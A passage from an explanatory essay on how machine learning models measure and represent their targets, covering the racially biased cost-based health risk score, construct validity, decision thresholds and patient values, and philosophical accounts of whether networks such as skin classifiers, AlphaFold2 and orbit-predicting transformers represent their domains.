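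The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy for health needs. A count treats mild and severe illness alike, and a patient needs access to a doctor to be diagnosed. If Black patients have more undiagnosed illness, the count understates their needs too. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that there is no single precise way to measure health, so a hospital can't solve the problem by looking for the one correct label.

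Doctors made the final decisions on enrolment, but their choices did little to correct the error, even though they had contextual information about each patient and were free to depart from the ranking. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores, a difference well within what chance could produce. Picking the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each level of score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

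*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that data scientists, ethics teams and clinicians each lacked knowledge that could have exposed the problem. It also stresses that the finding concerns one algorithm at one medical centre, which is true of the main study, but Obermeyer and colleagues regard the algorithm as typical of the industry. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a label combining cost with chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* puts the reduction at 84%.

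A more recent study, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, re-examines the choice among total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions. It tests AEquity, a method based on "subgroup learnability", roughly how readily a model can learn from each group's data. The researchers drew a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available records, and calculated their measure for each label, race and level of risk. They report that this sample was enough to identify the label with the least bias of this kind. If that holds elsewhere, a hospital could check its labels before paying for a full model. But the method only compares labels that somebody has already proposed and recorded, and it cannot show whether any of them identifies the patients who would benefit from a nurse.

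### Checking whether a measure fits

Social scientists faced this problem long before machine learning, because much of what they study, such as intelligence or social class, cannot be observed directly. They call the thing they want to measure a construct, and the procedure that yields a number for it an operationalization. Construct validity is how meaningful and useful the numbers are as measurements of the construct. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) argues that many harms blamed on algorithms come from treating a construct and its operationalization as the same thing.

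The fault can lie in how software assigns income to months. A Human Rights Watch report describes how the software for Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit, measured income over one-month periods starting from the date of a claim. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could have both wages fall in one period. The software would then add the two correct payments, wrongly treat the £2,000 total as the person's monthly income, and cut the benefit.

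Jacobs and Wallach ask about reliability before validity. A measure is reliable if similar inputs give similar measurements at different times. One New York teacher with 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 on a measure of effectiveness and 96 the next year. His teaching is unlikely to have changed that much, so the measure probably reflected something else. The cost score shows that reliability is not enough, because a perfectly stable score can still measure the wrong thing.

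Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects. The cost score does well on face validity, the degree to which measurements look plausible, because sicker patients cost more on average. It does worse on content validity, the degree to which a measure captures all of the construct and nothing else, because spending reflects access to care as well as illness. People could have seen this problem before collecting any data.

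Convergent validity is the extent to which a measure agrees with other measures of the same construct. Agreement can be misleading if the measures share a flaw. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated the ten most widely used health care algorithms of this type, including the one that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, by how well they predicted cost. An algorithm that used cost to stand for health need could do well in that comparison because the comparison had the same flaw.

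A test of discriminant validity checks whether a measure is picking up some other construct. Black Americans have poorer health on average, so one would expect Black patients to be well represented among those with the greatest needs, and their small share was a warning. A test of predictive validity checks whether the measurements predict related facts that did not go into them. The score failed this test because Black and White patients with similar predicted costs did not have similar health. The usual test in machine learning instead checks predictions of the same label on new patients.

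The remaining aspects are hypothesis validity and consequential validity. Hypothesis validity is whether the measurements support what people already have good reason to believe about the construct. Consequential validity concerns the effects of using the measurements, which for the cost score included sicker patients losing places to healthier ones. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, so passing a few of these checks would not have proved the score valid. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies their framework to language models that people use as judges, where a model's grade for an answer stands in for the answer's quality.

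### Explaining the choice of measure

A patient who did not get a place in the care programme might ask why. The hospital could tell her that her score was low, mainly because her medical bills last year were modest. Even if this were true, she would think the hospital had assessed how sick she was, and she would have no reason to mention that she had put off seeing a doctor because she couldn't get time off work.

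Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, calls an explanation representational if it accounts for an output by the choice of which features of the world go into a system and how people turn them into numbers. Most methods for explaining a model start after that choice and show which inputs mattered to a particular output. Kasirzadeh applies the idea to the care programme, where any adequate explanation of who got a place must include the decision to measure benefit by predicted cost.

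Kasirzadeh's main example is Nora, a capable job applicant whom a hiring algorithm rejects. The algorithm describes applicants by a few measured features, such as age and time spent in previous jobs. Suppose Nora has overcome very difficult circumstances, and that this matters for the job but cannot be inferred from those features. An explanation could then describe exactly how the features led to her rejection and still give no acceptable reason for it, because the employer had left out something relevant. Kasirzadeh also considers a case in which the algorithm rejects Nora because of her gender. Citing her gender correctly explains the output, but it also shows that the system should not have used that feature.

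A representational explanation lets people contest the choice of what a model predicts. The patient can argue that costs were the wrong thing to predict, without having to show that the algorithm predicted hers incorrectly. An individual doctor may be unable to answer that complaint, because the manufacturer chose the label and the hospital bought the product. The hospital therefore has to find out what the label was before it can take responsibility for its decisions. Kasirzadeh does not ask for this much explanation everywhere, since software that sorts dog photographs by breed for fun does not need it.

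### From a score to an action

Even a perfect label leaves a decision to make. Let $p$ be the probability that a patient has a disease. Let $B$ be the benefit of treating someone who has it, compared with not treating them, and $H$ the harm of treating someone who doesn't, both on the same scale. Treatment has an expected benefit of $pB$ and an expected harm of $(1-p)H$, so it is worthwhile when

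$$pB > (1-p)H, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > p^* = \frac{H}{H+B}$$

The threshold $p^*$ depends only on how large the benefit is relative to the harm. With $H=1$, it is 0.10 if $B=9$ and 0.25 if $B=3$. A patient with a probability of 0.15 should have treatment in the first case, where the expected gain is $0.15 \times 9 - 0.85 \times 1 = 0.5$, but not in the second, where it is $0.15 \times 3 - 0.85 \times 1 = -0.4$.

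The two cases could describe two people with the same disease and identical scores. One dreads missing a melanoma and hardly minds a scar. The other scars badly and has already had several needless biopsies. More data about moles would not settle which threshold is right, because the two people disagree about how much each outcome matters.

Every threshold implies a valuation of the benefit of catching a disease, $B$, relative to the harm of a false alarm, $H$, even if nobody chose it deliberately. A threshold of $t$ is correct only if $B/H = (1-t)/t$. Software that flags everything above 0.5 therefore treats the benefit and the harm as equal, which hardly anyone would accept for melanoma. The care programme's cut-off at the 97th percentile instead fixes the share of patients admitted. That makes sense when places are limited, but it doesn't show that the patients just below the line would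 gain less than the programme costs.

The derivation assumes that $p$ is accurate, so that about 15 of every 100 patients with a score of 0.15 have the disease. It also assumes that $p$ is the probability of the outcome that matters for the decision. If the model predicts a proxy label instead, moving the threshold changes how many people get treatment but does not correct the order in which the model ranks them. In the earlier example with a score of $6,000, any single cut-off would admit people from one group at a lower level of need than people from the other.

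### Whose values set the threshold

Philosophers of science discuss thresholds as a problem of inductive risk. Evidence never makes a claim certain, so accepting a claim risks believing something false, and rejecting it risks dismissing something true. Deciding how much each error matters takes a value judgement. Kasirzadeh extends this argument to algorithms, though she concedes that the extension takes some imagination. It takes very little in medicine, where the errors affect an identifiable patient who may have their own view of how much each one matters.

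The title of a 2022 article by Birch, Creel and colleagues, *Clinical decisions using AI must consider patient values*, states the conclusion this leads to. Duede cites the article when he warns that mistaken beliefs about what networks represent can lead to unethical decisions. The threshold formula supports the title's claim. If the right action depends on $H$ and $B$, and these differ between patients, a system that turns scores into actions without accounting for each patient's $H$ and $B$ will treat some patients against what they see as their own interests.

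Averaging patients' values does not remove the problem. If half the patients have $B=9$ and half have $B=3$, with $H=1$ throughout, a hospital might use the average benefit of 6 and get a threshold of about 0.14. A patient with $B=9$ and a probability of 0.12 would then miss a treatment she would want, and a patient with $B=3$ and a probability of 0.15 would get one he would rather avoid. *Transforming clinical reasoning*, a recent review, asks clinicians to ensure that decisions optimised for a population do not override an individual's priorities. A single threshold overrides the priorities of patients whose values are far from the average.

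Developers sometimes make a value choice earlier, when they choose the label the model is trained to predict. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* claims that most algorithms that recommend treatments choose the one that maximises life expectancy, although a patient may prefer to minimise pain. Adjusting a threshold would not help this patient, because a model trained only on length of life has no output about pain. The doctor has to get that information elsewhere.

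*Artificial intelligence, ethics, and hospital medicine* points out that hospital doctors routinely assess uncertain evidence and balance the risks of different choices. This is a reason for designers to build systems that report accurate probabilities and leave the value judgements to doctors. A system that outputs only "refer" or "reassure" doesn't fully leave those judgements to doctors, because a doctor who sees "reassure" can't tell whether the score was 0.01 or 0.24. Neither does a system that applies a cut-off before any doctor is involved. In the care programme, the software never prompted doctors to consider patients below the 55th percentile.

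Doctors who do see the probability still have to find out what the patient values. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Care* offers a guide for these conversations, built around values common in the literature, such as trust, privacy and safety. Its designers have not yet tested whether it changes decisions in practice. The listed values are also very general, so the two patients with the same score could both care about safety and still disagree about the biopsy, because one is worried about missing a cancer and the other about the risks of the procedure.

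Patients don't need exact values for $H$ and $B$ to make this decision. Few could give them, and their answers might change with the wording of the question. For a patient at 0.15, treatment is worthwhile if the benefit of catching the disease is more than about 5.7 times the harm of a needless treatment, since $0.85/0.15 \approx 5.7$. Someone who thinks the benefit is twenty times the harm, or only twice, doesn't need to be more precise. The doctor can also avoid asking for a ratio by explaining that about 15 in 100 people with this score have the disease and describing what treatment and waiting would each involve. Patients whose ratio is close to 5.7 will find the choice hard, but for them the two options are nearly equal in value.

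Personal thresholds work less well when treatment is scarce. Having a mole removed takes little from anyone else, but giving one person a place in a care programme means another goes without. If patients could secure a place by reporting that they valued it highly, the programme would favour those who knew to say so. The hospital therefore needs a common rule, and any rule will rank some people's needs above others'. The hospital can open that ranking to challenge by telling patients what the score predicts and why it chose that label and cut-off.

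## Whether a trained network as a whole represents its domain

A hospital that has chosen a good label and a sensible threshold still relies on premise 2 of the justifying argument, that the network is a sound stand-in for its domain. When a doctor infers from the network's score of 0.8 that a mole is probably a melanoma, she makes a surrogative inference, meaning that she reasons about a model to reach a conclusion about its target. People do the same with street maps and weather models, and philosophers of science disagree about what justifies these inferences. Some think a model has to resemble its target. Others think people only need a correct way of translating facts about the model into claims about the target. A third group holds that a model represents whatever scientists can justifiably use it to draw conclusions about.

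### Resemblance

On a similarity view, a model represents a target only if the two are sufficiently alike, though not necessarily in every respect. A street map is flat and made of paper, but its streets meet in the same order as the town's, which is the likeness a traveller needs.

Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, describes how Michael Tamir and Elay Shech used this idea in 2022 to question whether the 2017 skin-lesion classifier represents its target. The classifier was built on Inception v3, which takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, so its developers had to resize their photographs. The resized images differ from the larger originals and from moles as they appear on skin. Tamir and Shech suggest that this loss of similarity can weaken the network's representation of the disease.

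Resizing a photograph removes fine detail. If the photograph covers 30 millimetres of skin, each pixel in the resized image spans about 0.1 millimetres. The image still shows whether a mole is lopsided or has two colours, but a line of pigment half a pixel wide blurs into its surroundings. The objection therefore counts against conclusions that depend on very fine detail. It doesn't show that the network fails to represent moles at all, because the dermatologists in the 2017 comparison also judged images, and their opinions were still about moles.

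The network's calculations pose a harder problem for similarity views because they don't obviously resemble the disease. A melanoma grows as cells divide, while the network multiplies pixel values by weights and may depend on loose correlations instead of causes. Its outputs resemble biopsy results, but if that is enough for representation, every accurate predictor represents its target and the similarity view adds nothing to a measurement of accuracy. Otherwise, defenders of the view have to show that the network's internal structure resembles the disease in some way, which requires stating what each part of that structure corresponds to.

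Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* (2026), argues that nobody working with ordinary deep networks interprets them piece by piece. People can interpret even a very large linear statistical model this way, because each weight belongs to a named feature. A deep network often has far more weights than there are features in the data, and a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Kieval concludes that similarity views, and any others that require an objective relation between model and target, must deny that these networks represent their targets.

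### Translation

Sullivan thinks it is a mistake to require a model to resemble its target. She adopts the philosopher James Nguyen's interpretive view, on which a model represents its target if people can use it to draw true conclusions about the target, given the right rule for translating facts about the model into claims about the world. Nguyen's example is a photograph of Barack Obama with its colours inverted. It looks less like Obama than an ordinary photograph does, but someone who knows about the inversion can learn just as much about him from it. Sullivan thinks the resized skin images can likewise represent moles, though they need a different translation rule.

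The comparison slightly understates what resizing loses. Inverting a picture's colours can be undone exactly, but shrinking it merges neighbouring pixels, and no translation rule can recover what they showed separately. Sullivan's reply therefore works for whatever survives the shrinking, such as the mole's overall shape, and a sensible similarity view would claim about the same.

Her main comparison is with toy models, which are extremely simple, highly idealized models that scientists use to study real things. In 1971, the economist Thomas Schelling modelled racial segregation on a checkerboard. Each piece moves if too few of its neighbours belong to its own group. In one version, pieces tolerate being in the minority and move only when more than 70% of their neighbours belong to the other group, but the board still ends up segregated. Unlike in real cities, moving costs nothing in the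 model, any empty square is available, there is no institutional racism, and every piece moves for the same reason.

Segregation is inevitable in the model, but Nguyen's translation rule turns this result into a weaker and less specific claim about the world, that a city whose residents have a weak preference about their neighbours' race is susceptible to segregation. This claim may well be true even though no city resembles the board.

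For the skin classifier, Sullivan proposes a two-step translation. An interpretability method, such as a heat map, first turns the network's weights into features that people understand. A second rule then connects those features to the disease. Suppose the method shows that differences in pigmentation contributed most to the network classifying a particular mole as melanoma. The translated claim would be that such differences may indicate melanoma, not that they always do or that they cause it.

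The second step goes wrong if the heat map misidentifies the features, so the interpretive view still depends on premise 4. Sullivan accepts this, noting that interpretability methods are themselves idealized models and that nobody may know the right translation for a given network.

Sartori's *Smugglers of reference* discusses a related account that separates two ways in which a conclusion can be correct. It is derivationally correct if people have read the model properly, and factually correct if the target has the property they attribute to it. A doctor can interpret the classifier's score correctly and still be wrong about the mole. She needs evidence from outside the model, such as a biopsy, to find out whether she is wrong. Sartori also notes that a model of the solar system with the Earth at its centre still represents the solar system, only inaccurately. On this account, even if everyone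 agrees that a network represents skin disease, that agreement gives them no reason to believe its predictions.

### The link between model and target

Sullivan puts a similar limit on her own view. She thinks most machine learning models provide only how-possibly explanations, which describe how something could come about without showing that it does. For example, Schelling's model shows that mild preferences for similar neighbors could segregate a city, but finding out whether they segregated Chicago requires studying people's reasons for moving there.

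She uses the term "link uncertainty" for a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting the model to the target phenomenon. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, recount her earlier argument that link uncertainty is low for the skin-lesion classifier. Medicine already has good evidence that a lesion's appearance is related to its type, and the network receives a picture of the lesion. Any pattern it finds is therefore worth investigating, even if the pattern isn't causal.

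This is a good reason to expect photographs to contain useful information, but it doesn't show that a particular network uses the information dermatologists consider useful. Buijsman and Durán object that Sullivan doesn't explain how to identify the correlations a network relies on, or what to do if they are too complex to understand. They also cite Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart, who point out that Schelling knew which process to look for in real cities because he wrote the checkerboard's rule for moving, whereas nobody wrote the skin classifier's rule.

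Scientists can sometimes reduce link uncertainty by comparing a network with established theory. Benedikt Knüsel and Christoph Baumberger compared a machine learning model of the historical rise in average temperature with a simple physical model consisting of one differential equation. In both models, the predicted rise depended on whether the inputs included human activity. Knüsel and Baumberger argue that the learned model can help explain the warming because of this agreement, its accuracy and its fit with known physics. Buijsman and Durán doubt that scientists can reduce link uncertainty enough without a transparent physical model for comparison. If they are right, scientists can trust a learned model as an explanation mainly for phenomena they can already explain.

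### What scientists have to justify

On inferential views, a map represents a town because it supports conclusions about the town. Similarity theorists reverse this explanation. Mauricio Suárez's *An inferential conception of scientific representation* (2004) gives an early version of the inferential view, with two necessary conditions. Representation must be directed from the model to the target, and people must be able to use the model to reason about the target.

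Khalifa, Millson and Risjord (2022), in *Scientific Representation*, give a stricter version, in which a model represents a target if and only if it has scientifically justified consequences that answer questions about the target. Scientists justify those consequences by securing five entitlements, which a scientific community has to establish before anyone may rely on the inference.

| Entitlement | What scientists have to establish | Example for a skin classifier |
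|---|---|---|
| Derivation | The result really follows from the model | The program ran correctly and gave 0.8 |
| Characterization | The elements of the model have a justified interpretation | Each important internal quantity stands for something about skin |
| Relevance | The model, so interpreted, can answer the question despite its idealizations | Resized photographs are good enough to separate melanomas from moles |
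| Measurement | The methods for obtaining the model's values are sound | The photographs and biopsy labels are good |
| No defeaters | No fact refutes the conclusion or undercuts the support for it | There is no tattoo under the mole that changes its colour |

Khalifa and colleagues illustrate characterization with a pair of equations from ecology:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \alpha x - \beta xy, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = \delta xy - \gamma y$$

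One can show by mathematics alone that $x$ and $y$ in these equations rise and fall in cycles, and that both stay constant when $x = \gamma/\delta$ and $y = \alpha/\beta$. In the 1920s Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra interpreted $x$ as the number of prey and $y$ as the number of predators. The term $\alpha x$ then stands for the growth of the prey population, $\beta xy$ for the prey that predators eat, $\delta xy$ for the growth of the predator population, and $\gamma y$ for predators that die or leave. An ecologist needs this interpretation to conclude from the equations that populations of predators and prey might be stable under certain conditions.

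The interpretation also has to be defensible. If $\alpha x$ stands for growth, the model implies that prey without predators would multiply forever, which no real species does. Ecologists debated whether this was an acceptable idealization, and they could do so because they knew what the term was supposed to mean.

Kieval argues that people who use generic networks secure most of the entitlements but not characterization. They secure relevance through their choices about architecture and data processing, measurement through their choices about sampling and input variables, and derivation by reading off the output. But they have no agreed interpretation of what lies between input and output, so they cannot have the ecologists' debate. If all five entitlements are necessary, a generic network doesn't represent its target.

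One could instead relax the requirements. Suárez might count any practice of using one thing to draw conclusions about another as representation, and networks would then qualify easily. Kieval worries that this makes "representation" almost trivial. He grants that a network's predictions have definite content, so the outputs can represent a target even if the network itself does not. The 0.8 for the mole can therefore be a probability of melanoma without the network being a model of skin disease in the way that Lotka and Volterra's equations are a model of predators and prey.

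Researchers can examine a trained network's internal states to try to supply the missing interpretation. Kieval thinks such methods mainly explain the network and don't necessarily give anyone a usable model of the target. There is a further dispute about whether parts of a network stand for parts of the world, and Duede is sceptical that they do.

Sartori objects that the inferential view itself tacitly depends on denotation, the relation between a symbol and the thing it stands for. Volterra's variable for prey had to stand for fish in the Adriatic before anyone could draw a conclusion about those fish. This objection does little to weaken claims about networks, because engineers have already decided what the outputs denote.

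### Theory built into the design

Kieval thinks designers can make up for the missing characterization in some networks. If they know something about the target, they can build a network so that it can learn only certain kinds of pattern, or learns them more readily. Kieval calls this indirect characterization. The designers still don't know what each internal state means, but they have a reason to think the states track real structure in the target, though later evidence could overturn that reason.

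His example is AlphaFold2, a network from Google DeepMind that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. It estimates the distances between pairs of amino acids, and Kieval describes how its designers modified the network's operations so that these estimates conform to the triangle inequality:

$$d_{ik} \le d_{ij} + d_{jk}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between amino acids $i$ and $j$. If $i$ is 5 units from $j$ and $j$ is 4 units from $k$, then $i$ cannot be more than 9 units from $k$. A network without this constraint could predict three distances that no three points in space can have.

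The triangle inequality is weak knowledge about proteins, however, because it is true of any three points. It excludes impossible shapes but doesn't determine which possible shape a protein takes. Buijsman and Durán quote biologists who attribute much of AlphaFold2's success to its data, because the library of known structures for single protein domains was essentially complete. New proteins therefore seldom differ much from those in its training data. Buijsman and Durán also cite a misleading prediction. AlphaFold2 can accurately predict the fold of a single haemoglobin chain, although that chain would never exist in nature on its own or without haem, an iron-containing group.

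A drug designer could use the predicted fold as a guide to the chain's shape within the whole molecule, but couldn't conclude that the chain would fold that way alone in a test tube. The network's design and data support conclusions about that shape, but not about how folding happens.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) offers a more optimistic argument based on predictive success. It adapts the "no miracles" argument, which philosophers use to defend belief in scientific theories. A theory that kept making correct new predictions without describing anything real would seem miraculous. According to the adapted argument, networks also make accurate predictions about new cases, so we have good reason to think that their internal representations correspond to things in the world.

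The movement of planets is a good place to test this, because physicists know what the right answer looks like. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses and could predict them almost perfectly. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet. With $m_1$ and $m_2$ for the two masses and $r$ for the distance between them, the force is

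$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Kepler's geometry describes elliptical orbits, but Newton's law also applies to problems that don't involve ellipses. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a network that matches Kepler's geometry at predicting orbits would also learn Newton's mechanics.

They simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a sun, each sequence with 1,000 observations. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and used the bins as tokens, the units that a language model uses to represent text. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on 20 billion of these tokens to predict the next position. It had 109 million parameters. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the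 average.

To find out what else the network had learned, Vafa and colleagues devised a test they call an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to fill gaps in the data in one way and not another. Someone who understands gravity needs only a few examples to solve a new problem about it, so a network that has learned Newton's mechanics should also generalize from a few examples as Newton's mechanics would suggest. The test has three steps:

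1. Researchers create many small artificial datasets in which the answer depends only on the planets' state, meaning their masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues made 100.
2. They continue training the network on each dataset separately and record its answers for new inputs.
3. They compare those answers with the answers of an "oracle", a model that receives the state directly.

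The network did poorly, often giving similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

Vafa and colleagues also trained the model to predict the force on each planet. When they gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on force magnitudes from 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions followed. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, and three did not include distance. The oracle's predictions gave the correct law every time.

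Vafa and colleagues trained several types of network to predict moves in the board game Othello, and about 90% or more of the networks' top choices were legal. They then tested whether each network treated two sequences of moves alike when they led to the same board, and differently when they led to different boards. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.703 for treating the same board alike, and a transformer without that training scored 0.708. For telling different boards apart, the trained transformer scored 0.624 and the other scored 0.843. Training made the other types of network better at treating the same board alike, but it made every type worse at telling different boards apart.

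The networks tended to confuse boards that allowed the same next moves. When the team trained one of them to reconstruct the whole board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves. It had learned enough about the board to do the task it was originally trained on. Similarly, training a classifier to separate melanomas from moles pushes it to learn whatever separates them in its photographs, but not anything else about skin.

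These tests show that the orbit network didn't readily use information about forces on new problems, though it may still have contained some. That is enough to block a simple version of the no miracles argument. The network's predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, but anyone who concluded from them that it would also be right about gravity would have been badly wrong.

### Constraints that change what a network learns

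Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the reason to the 7,000 bins. In the original network, each bin starts with its own random list of 768 numbers, so the lists for two neighbouring positions are at first no more alike than those for two distant ones. The network has to learn from data which bins are close together. They trained linear probes on these lists and recovered each coordinate with an $R^2$ of only about 0.86. Planets on a circular orbit appeared as a fuzzy cloud. The force depends on distance, which a network with such an imprecise map of space would struggle to calculate.

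In smaller experiments with a one-dimensional wave, the quality of the map followed a simple rule. With $V$ for the number of bins and $D$ for the number of training tokens,

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}$$

Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map. Using fewer bins makes the map easier to learn but the predictions coarser.

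Liu and colleagues then built three constraints into their own networks. They first replaced the bins with continuous coordinates, so nearby positions had nearby values from the start. This made small errors accumulate when the network predicted many steps ahead, so simulated planets often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the positions during training taught the network to recover from such errors. With the best amount of noise, networks using continuous coordinates predicted better than networks using bins at every dataset size they tried.

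The third constraint was how much of the past the network could see. In Newton's mechanics, the next position depends on the current position and velocity, and two recent positions are enough to estimate the velocity. For a short time step $\Delta t$, with $\mathbf{r}$ for the planet's position measured from the sun,

$$\mathbf{r}(t+\Delta t) \approx 2\,\mathbf{r}(t) - \mathbf{r}(t-\Delta t) + \mathbf{a}(t)\,\Delta t^2, \qquad \mathbf{a} = -GM\,\frac{\mathbf{r}}{\|\mathbf{r}\|^3}$$

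A network given only the last two positions has everything on the right-hand side except the acceleration $\mathbf{a}$, so it has to compute $\mathbf{a}$, which is the force per unit of mass. A network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to the planet's past path and continue along it.

The probe results matched this reasoning. Probes recovered the force with an $R^2$ of about 0.999 from networks given two positions, compared with about 0.9 from networks given 100. For the shape and orientation of the ellipse, the $R^2$ was about 0.9 with two positions and 0.998 with 100. Liu and colleagues call the two-position networks Newtonian and the 100-position networks Keplerian. The Keplerian networks made smaller errors, especially over many steps, so someone choosing between the two kinds by accuracy would have picked the one that represented force less well.

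These results support Kieval's claim that constraints from theory affect what a network represents. They also support a modest form of the no miracles argument, since an ellipse is a real feature of an orbit, even though it doesn't cause the motion. But the probes don't show that the networks use the information. Liu and colleagues also kept the sun's pull the same in every orbit ($GM = 1$), so even a network that represents force perfectly in these orbits need not represent how force depends on mass. And they chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's equations, whereas dermatologists have no equation for melanoma that a designer could use to decide what to leave out.

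Liu and colleagues speculate that a network which has learned the mechanism would perform better in situations unlike its training data. Suppose a spacecraft on an elliptical orbit briefly fires its engine. Two observations later, a network that takes the last two positions as input has only positions from the new orbit, and should predict well if that orbit is similar to those it was trained on. A network that takes the last 100 positions would still have mostly positions from the old orbit. An accuracy test on undisturbed orbits would favour the second network and would not reveal this problem.

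### A new patient

Suppose a patient has a mole on the sole of her foot, and the classifier's developers had few photographs of soles. The classifier gives the mole a low score. Whether the doctor can reassure the patient depends partly on which account of representation the doctor accepts.

On a similarity view, she can apply the earlier test results if this mole is like the tested moles in the respects that matter. She can compare size, colour and image quality, but the skin on the sole is thicker and has ridges. As Duede argued, nobody knows in advance which differences affect an opaque network's output. She can treat the score as relevant evidence but can't assume it is as reliable as it was in the tests.

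On Sullivan's view, the doctor may be able to translate the score into a claim about what certain features could indicate. This helps more with a high score than with a low one. A possible sign of melanoma may be reason enough for a biopsy, but a possible sign that the mole is harmless is a poor reason to send the patient home. To reassure the patient, the doctor needs evidence that the link holds for soles, such as biopsy results from similar moles.

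On Khalifa and colleagues' account, the doctor has to check the entitlements for this particular question. The unusual location may be a defeater, because it undercuts the support the earlier tests gave the score. If a later study shows that the classifier works on soles, the location no longer counts against the score. On a strict reading, the missing characterization still prevents the network from representing skin disease, so the doctor couldn't defend the score by saying that the network represents skin disease, but she could still appeal to measured reliability.

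Kieval's version would give the doctor a little more if the design contained relevant medical knowledge. In the 2017 classifier, dermatologists' knowledge shaped the training classes but not the layers. The convolutional layers do treat every part of the picture alike, which fits the fact that a melanoma is the same disease in the corner of a photograph as in the centre. That gives her some reason not to worry if the mole is off-centre, but no reason to think that a pattern means the same thing on the sole of a foot as on an arm.

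Users of some networks can tell when they have left the range in which the network works. Buijsman and Durán describe a network that replaces part of a climate model and fails when sea-surface temperatures rise more than 4 degrees Celsius, which is beyond the range of its training data. A climate scientist can check the temperature and stop using the network above that limit. A doctor using a mole classifier can record that a mole is on the sole of a foot, but until someone tests the classifier on such moles, she doesn't know whether it works on them.

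## Whether parts of a network represent parts of the world

When a doctor tells a patient that the network detected an irregular border, that reason is true only if the network's representation is decomposable, meaning that each part stands for a separate aspect of the target. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* raises the worry that some parts of a network, such as its weights, may have no meaning. Duede thinks networks do represent their targets, but also doubts that they do so part by part.

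### A regression and a gas on a grid

Duede contrasts two kinds of model. One is a linear regression, such as

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2$$

Suppose a linear model predicts a person's blood pressure, $y$, from their age in years, $x_1$, and the grams of salt they eat each day, $x_2$. If $\beta_2$, the coefficient on $x_2$, is 1.5, two people of the same age whose salt intake differs by one gram have predicted blood pressures 1.5 units apart. The whole equation represents blood pressure, but each term also represents something, and someone can pick out the salt term, explain what it stands for and compare it with data.

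A lattice gas is a model of a flowing fluid. Identical particles hop between the points of a triangular grid, all at the same speed. When particles meet, they change direction according to simple rules that conserve their number and total momentum. Averaged over large areas, their motion is much like that of a real fluid. But real molecules don't move along a grid at a single speed, and no particle in the model stands for a particular molecule. The model therefore represents the fluid even though most of its parts don't individually represent anything.

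Duede thinks deep networks are more like the lattice gas in this respect, but he doesn't think they are minimal models, which work because the details they leave out don't affect the behaviour in question. Physicists can explain why a lattice gas works, since large-scale flow depends mainly on conserving particles and momentum and on the symmetry of the grid. Nobody has a comparable explanation of why a skin classifier could work without parts that represent borders or colours.

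The lattice gas does have some meaningful parts, but they are larger than a particle. In a patch containing $N$ particles with velocities $\mathbf{c}_j$, the flow velocity is

$$\mathbf{u} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{c}_j$$

If 60 of the 100 particles in a patch of simulated fluid move right at speed 1 and the other 40 move left at the same speed, the patch's average velocity is 0.2 to the right. This average represents the velocity of the real fluid at the corresponding place, although no particle moves at 0.2. So combinations of a model's smallest parts may represent something even if the parts themselves represent nothing.

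Duede's conclusion changed between versions of his article. In the 2023 version, he calls networks highly idealized models, meaning that they heavily distort their targets. In the 2025 revision, he says that people generally have no good reason to believe that networks contain stable, local parts that each represent something, and he describes a network's capacity to represent as largely global. These claims differ because an idealized model can still have meaningful parts. For example, the growth term in Lotka and Volterra's equations is unrealistic but still stands for growth. The newer claim is about evidence, so it allows that networks might have meaningful parts that nobody has found yet.

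### ElemNet and the periodic table

Duede's worked example is ElemNet, a 17-layer network that Jha, Ward and colleagues (2018) trained to predict a compound's formation energy, the energy change when the compound forms from its elements. A lower value usually means a more stable compound. The network's input is 86 numbers, each the fraction of one element in the compound. For table salt, the entries for sodium and chlorine are both 0.5 and the rest are zero. The input doesn't include an element's position in the periodic table or how many electrons it tends to give up.

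Jha and colleagues used energies that other researchers had calculated from quantum mechanics for about 256,000 compounds. ElemNet's average error was 0.050 electronvolts per atom, compared with 0.071 for the best conventional model, which used 145 expert-designed physical and chemical attributes. They also retrained both models without any of the 561 compounds that contain both titanium and oxygen. ElemNet's average error on those compounds was still lower, at 0.138 compared with 0.198.

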